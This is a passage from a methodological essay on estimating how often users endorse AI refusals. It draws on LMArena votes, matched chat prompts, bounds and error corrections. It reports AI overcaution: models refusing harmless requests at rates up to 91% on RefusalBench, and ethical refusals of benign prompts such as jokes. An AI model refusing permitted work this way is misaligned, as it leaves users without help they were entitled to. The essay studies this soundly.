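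Some withheld answers later become safe to show. For example, tracking instructions may rely on a software fault that has since been fixed, and a student who asked an AI system to complete a take-home exam can see the answers once the grades are final. These cases are rare but especially valuable because the system had a good reason to refuse, although hindsight bias may be strong.

Sometimes the model has already given the answer to someone else. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched two large collections of real chats for near-identical prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For example, two people sent one model the same request for a gangster's speech, "a little more violent", and only one got it. Such a pair gives researchers a real example of what the model writes when it doesn't refuse, but an expert still has to check that the answer is safe to show.

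These pairs are scarce when a model refuses consistently. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts in its sample, which left too few answered prompts for Kireyev to make a precise comparison. Requests that a model refuses every time, which may well be the most dangerous, produce no pairs.

### When the user saw another model's answer

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. If one model refuses and the other answers, the user reads both replies. Researchers could ask that user about the refusal later without revealing anything new. The answer comes from a different model, though, so it may be better or worse than the one the refusing model would have written.

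In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest, again separating ethical refusals from technical ones.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
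| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

After Pasch controlled for the model and for the length and relevance of the reply, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.

This is a large penalty, but it doesn't mean that only 4% of users endorse a refusal once they have seen an answer. People vote immediately, and they vote on which reply is better. Ruth might vote for the model that gave her a fasting plan but be glad a month later that her usual AI system had refused. Researchers would have to contact her again to find out.

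The voters are also unusual because they chose to visit a website for comparing AI models, and some may send prompts just to see which model will refuse. Seventy percent of the ethical refusals were replies to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as harmful, including requests for lighthearted jokes and help with cheating in video games.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, also used LMArena votes, but they tried to explain the decision to make a risky request. They estimated a discrete choice model, which is used to infer what people value from the options they pick. It covers both whether users send safe or risky prompts and which AI model they prefer, given that it might refuse. They found that proprietary models gave better replies than open-source ones but refused more often, which allowed lower-quality open-source models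 to compete for risky prompts.

If people take risky requests to whichever model will answer them, those who most object to a strict model's refusals may already have left it. A study that recruits only current users could then find high endorsement partly because it misses the people who would have rejected the refusals.

### Why these refusals mislead on their own

A simple study would question only the refused users who can safely read their withheld answers, and apply the result to all refused users. This would probably understate endorsement, as a mild matched case would, because there was usually little reason to withhold an answer that is safe to show.

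Votes on LMArena give this some support. Pasch found that ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons and lost 43% when the moderation tool had flagged the prompt, compared with 7% and 55% when it hadn't. Some of this difference may arise because the competing model is more likely to refuse a flagged prompt too, which leaves the user with nothing better to vote for. Refusals won 15% of the time on prompts flagged as illicit, but only 5% on those flagged as violent or sexual.

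Users like Owen may still object more as answers get more dangerous, because those answers are also more useful to them. Endorsement is therefore likely, but not certain, to be higher for refusals where researchers can't show the answer.

Users' behavior after a refusal is harder to interpret. Kireyev measured whether people sent another message after the model's first reply, and compared refused prompts with similar ones it had answered. In a general sample of chats, a refusal by GPT-4o made people 7.6 percentage points less likely to continue, but the drop was only 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts.

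Many people who continue a chat after a refusal haven't accepted it. In the risky sample for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Leaving is just as ambiguous, since Ruth might close the chat because she has decided to call a doctor. The results therefore don't show that people accept refusals of risky requests more readily.

Kireyev's results also show that a comparison can mislead badly when the requests differ. Users of the model Koala-13B were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after another reply. After he adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant, so most of the original gap came from the kind of request that gets refused. Comparing refusals that withhold safe answers with refusals that withhold dangerous ones could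 mislead in the same way.

### What the missing verdicts could be

Researchers can start by calculating the lowest and highest results consistent with the verdicts they have, without assuming anything about the missing ones. This approach is associated with the economist Charles Manski.

Suppose a study covers 1,000 refusals, each with a different user. Researchers can show the full answer to 400 of the users, and 100 of those 400 endorse the refusal. Researchers can't show the other 600 their answers. If none of the 600 would endorse the refusal, the overall endorsement rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. If all of them would, it is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%.

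The range is 60 points wide because 60% of the verdicts are missing. A study of 100,000 refusals with the same proportions would have a range just as wide. The only ways to narrow it are to show more answers or to assume something about the users who can't see theirs.

This makes companies harder to compare, because a system that makes few mistaken refusals has few answers that researchers can show. *RefusalBench* tested models on biology prompts. Among nine models that reliably refused the clearly dangerous prompts, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

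If two systems with those rates each received 900 harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones, and both refused all the dangerous ones, the careful system would make 127 refusals. Researchers could show the withheld answers for only 27 of them, so its range would be 79 points wide. The overcautious system would make 919 refusals, 819 of them mistaken, and its range would be 11 points wide. Researchers could therefore learn very little about endorsement of the better system's refusals, though they could measure it quite precisely for the worse system.

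A modest assumption narrows the range. If the 600 users in the first example would endorse their refusals at least as often as the 400 did, at least 150 of them would. This raises the bottom of the range for the overall rate from 10% to 25% but leaves the top at 70%.

### Two ways to correct for the summary's errors

To learn more, the researchers add a summary. The 400 users judge the refusal after reading a summary, then read the full answer and judge it again:

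| | Endorsed after the full answer | Rejected after the full answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed after the summary | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Rejected after the summary | 20 | 220 | 240 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Endorsement was 40% with the summary and 25% with the full answer, so the substitution error is 15 percentage points. The other 600 users read only a summary, and 55% of them endorsed the refusal.

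Statisticians have studied almost the same problem with AI models that grade other models' work. The AI grades everything, people grade a small part of it, and researchers use the overlap to correct the rest. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main kinds of correction.

One is to subtract the average error:

55% − (40% − 25%) = 40%

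On this estimate, 240 of the 600 would endorse the refusal after reading the full answer. Of the other 400, 100 did so, which brings the total to 340 out of 1,000, or 34%.

The other is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which researchers also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It treats the summary as a test that sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Among the 400, the summary led 80% of true endorsers to endorse the refusal (80 of 100), along with 26.7% of true rejecters (80 of 300). If a share θ of the 600 would endorse after full disclosure, and the summary affects them in the same way, then:

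0.55 = 0.80θ + 0.267(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (0.55 − 0.267) / (0.80 − 0.267) = 0.53

So about 319 of the 600 would endorse the refusal, and the overall rate is 42%.

The estimates differ because the average error depends on the share of endorsers. Most of the 400 were rejecters, so the summary could sway many people towards endorsement and few away from it. If 53% of the 600 are true endorsers, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The summary then overstates endorsement by only about 2 points, so subtracting 15 is far too much.

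For the 40% estimate to be right, the summary must mislead the 600 at different rates than the old error rates. With 240 true endorsers and 360 true rejecters, the old rates would produce 288 endorsements after the summary. The study found 330, which is 42 more.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out what each method assumes. Subtraction assumes the average error is the same in both groups. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the share of true endorsers to differ between the groups, but assumes that true endorsers respond to the summary in the same way in both groups, and that true rejecters do too.

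They also describe a method that assumes a verdict on the summary means the same thing in both groups. Half of the 160 people who endorsed the refusal after the summary still endorsed it after the full answer, and 20 of the 240 who had rejected it changed their minds. Applying those proportions to the 600 gives 31% endorsement in that group and 29% overall. So the same data can support a third result, lower than the other two.

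### Which assumption to believe

The 600 refusals withheld more dangerous answers, so their endorsement rate probably differs from the 25% among the 400. This favours the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment on this kind of difference. About 51% of the cases to be estimated were positive, but the researchers varied the share of positives in the cases they used to work out the correction. When that share was 30% or 70%, a method that translated the AI judge's scores into expected human verdicts was off by 14 percentage points, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed within 1 point on average.

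But that experiment changed only the mix of cases. A study of refused users also has to change the summaries, because more dangerous answers usually need vaguer ones, and users who know less about the answer will probably make different mistakes.

Suppose the vaguer summaries still lead 80% of true endorsers to endorse the refusal, but also lead 40% of true rejecters to endorse it, instead of 26.7%. The correct result is then (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40), or 37.5%, instead of 53%. A 13-point difference in one error rate shifts the result by about 16 points, and the researchers could not detect that difference in the data from the 600.

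*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting results with borrowed error rates can be worse than not correcting them. Fiedler simulated a comparison of two AI models by a judge that graded one of them more accurately than the other. When the gap in the judge's accuracy was large enough, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one. In a test with real biology questions, one corrected comparison indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

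The danger is greatest when the substitute barely separates endorsers from rejecters. Youden's J, the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, measures how well the substitute separates them. Dividing by J nearly doubles any error in the numerator when J is 0.53, as in the example, and multiplies it by ten when J is 0.1.

A small J also makes the estimate less precise. If the users are random samples of the two groups, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for the 600 is 53%, plus or minus 12 percentage points, while the subtraction estimate is 40%, plus or minus 6. Chen and colleagues prove that subtraction has the smaller variance in large samples, but their proof assumes that the cases with known verdicts are a random selection of all the cases. Choosing cases because their answers are safe to show breaks that assumption, so the narrower margin could make a wrong result look more certain.

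### How far the result could move

Since nobody knows how large the summary's error is among the 600, researchers can report the result for a range of possible errors. Each row below subtracts a different error from the measured 55%:

| Summary's error among the 600 | Endorsement among the 600 | Overall endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 65% | 49% |
| 0 | 55% | 43% |
| +2 (the Rogan–Gladen result) | 53% | 42% |
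| +15 (the same as among the 400) | 40% | 34% |
| +30 | 25% | 25% |

If the error lies between −10 and +30 points, overall endorsement is between 25% and 49%. This is much narrower than the original range of 10% to 70%, but only because of the limits on the error. The +30 limit has a natural interpretation, because an error of that size would mean that the 600 endorse their refusals exactly as often as the 400 do. The −10 limit needs its own justification, such as the largest understatement researchers have seen in any group whose answers they could show.

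The summary would have to understate endorsement among the 600 by about 12 points for half of all the users to endorse their refusals. It overstated endorsement by 15 points among the 400, so someone who believes that most refused users endorse their refusals would have to explain why the error runs in the opposite direction among the 600.

Kireyev uses a similar check, developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. It measures how strongly an unmeasured difference between similar prompts would have to affect the odds of a refusal before it could overturn a result. In six of his 13 main comparisons, the difference would have to more than triple the odds. The check doesn't rule out such a difference, but it lets critics debate a specific size.

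### A study that would narrow the range

Using several substitutes on the same cases would help researchers find out which corrections fail. The 400 users could judge a summary, a redacted preview or an expert's answers to their questions before reading the full answer, and the 600 could judge the same three substitutes. If the corrected rates for the 600 were 53% with the summary and 30% with the preview, at least one correction would be wrong.

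If the rates agreed, the researchers could be more confident, but all three substitutes might leave out the same important detail. Kireyev makes this point about his four estimation methods, since their agreement does not test an assumption they all share.

Reading a substitute can also affect the later verdict. A user who has just endorsed a refusal after reading a summary may stick to that opinion to seem consistent, which would make the summary look more accurate than it is. The researchers should therefore show the full answer straight away to a random part of the 400. If 20% of those users endorse the refusal, compared with 25% of those who read a summary first, reading the summary has probably influenced the later verdict.

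Researchers can grade the danger of each answer, say from 1 to 10, to check whether a correction still works as the danger increases. If answers up to grade 3 are safe to show, they could work out the summary's error rates from grades 1 and 2, use those rates to correct the result at grade 3, and compare it with what grade 3 users say after reading the full answer. If the corrected endorsement rate is 45% and the real one is 35%, the correction is off by 10 points after only one grade, so researchers shouldn't trust it at grade 8.

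The summaries in this test should be as vague as summaries of dangerous answers have to be. Otherwise the researchers would measure how well detailed summaries work and apply the result to users who received vague ones. They should also report the error rates and J separately for each grade. Fiedler recommends a similar check before applying one group's error rates to another, and warns that finding no clear difference is not enough to show that the rates are the same.

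Answers that have stopped being dangerous are the best test at higher grades. If 100 users could read such answers, and the summary's errors varied about as much as they did among the 400, the researchers could measure its average error to within about 9 percentage points. With 20 users, the margin would be about 21 points, but the researchers could still rule out a very large error.

Before seeing any results, the researchers should state the highest grade at which they will apply a correction. Suppose they go one grade beyond the answers they can show, to grade 4. Of the 600 refusals, 200 are at grade 4 and 400 are higher. If the corrected endorsement rate at grade 4 is 40%, that adds 80 endorsements to the 100 from users who read their answers. The researchers make no estimate for the remaining 400, so overall endorsement could be from 18% to 58%.
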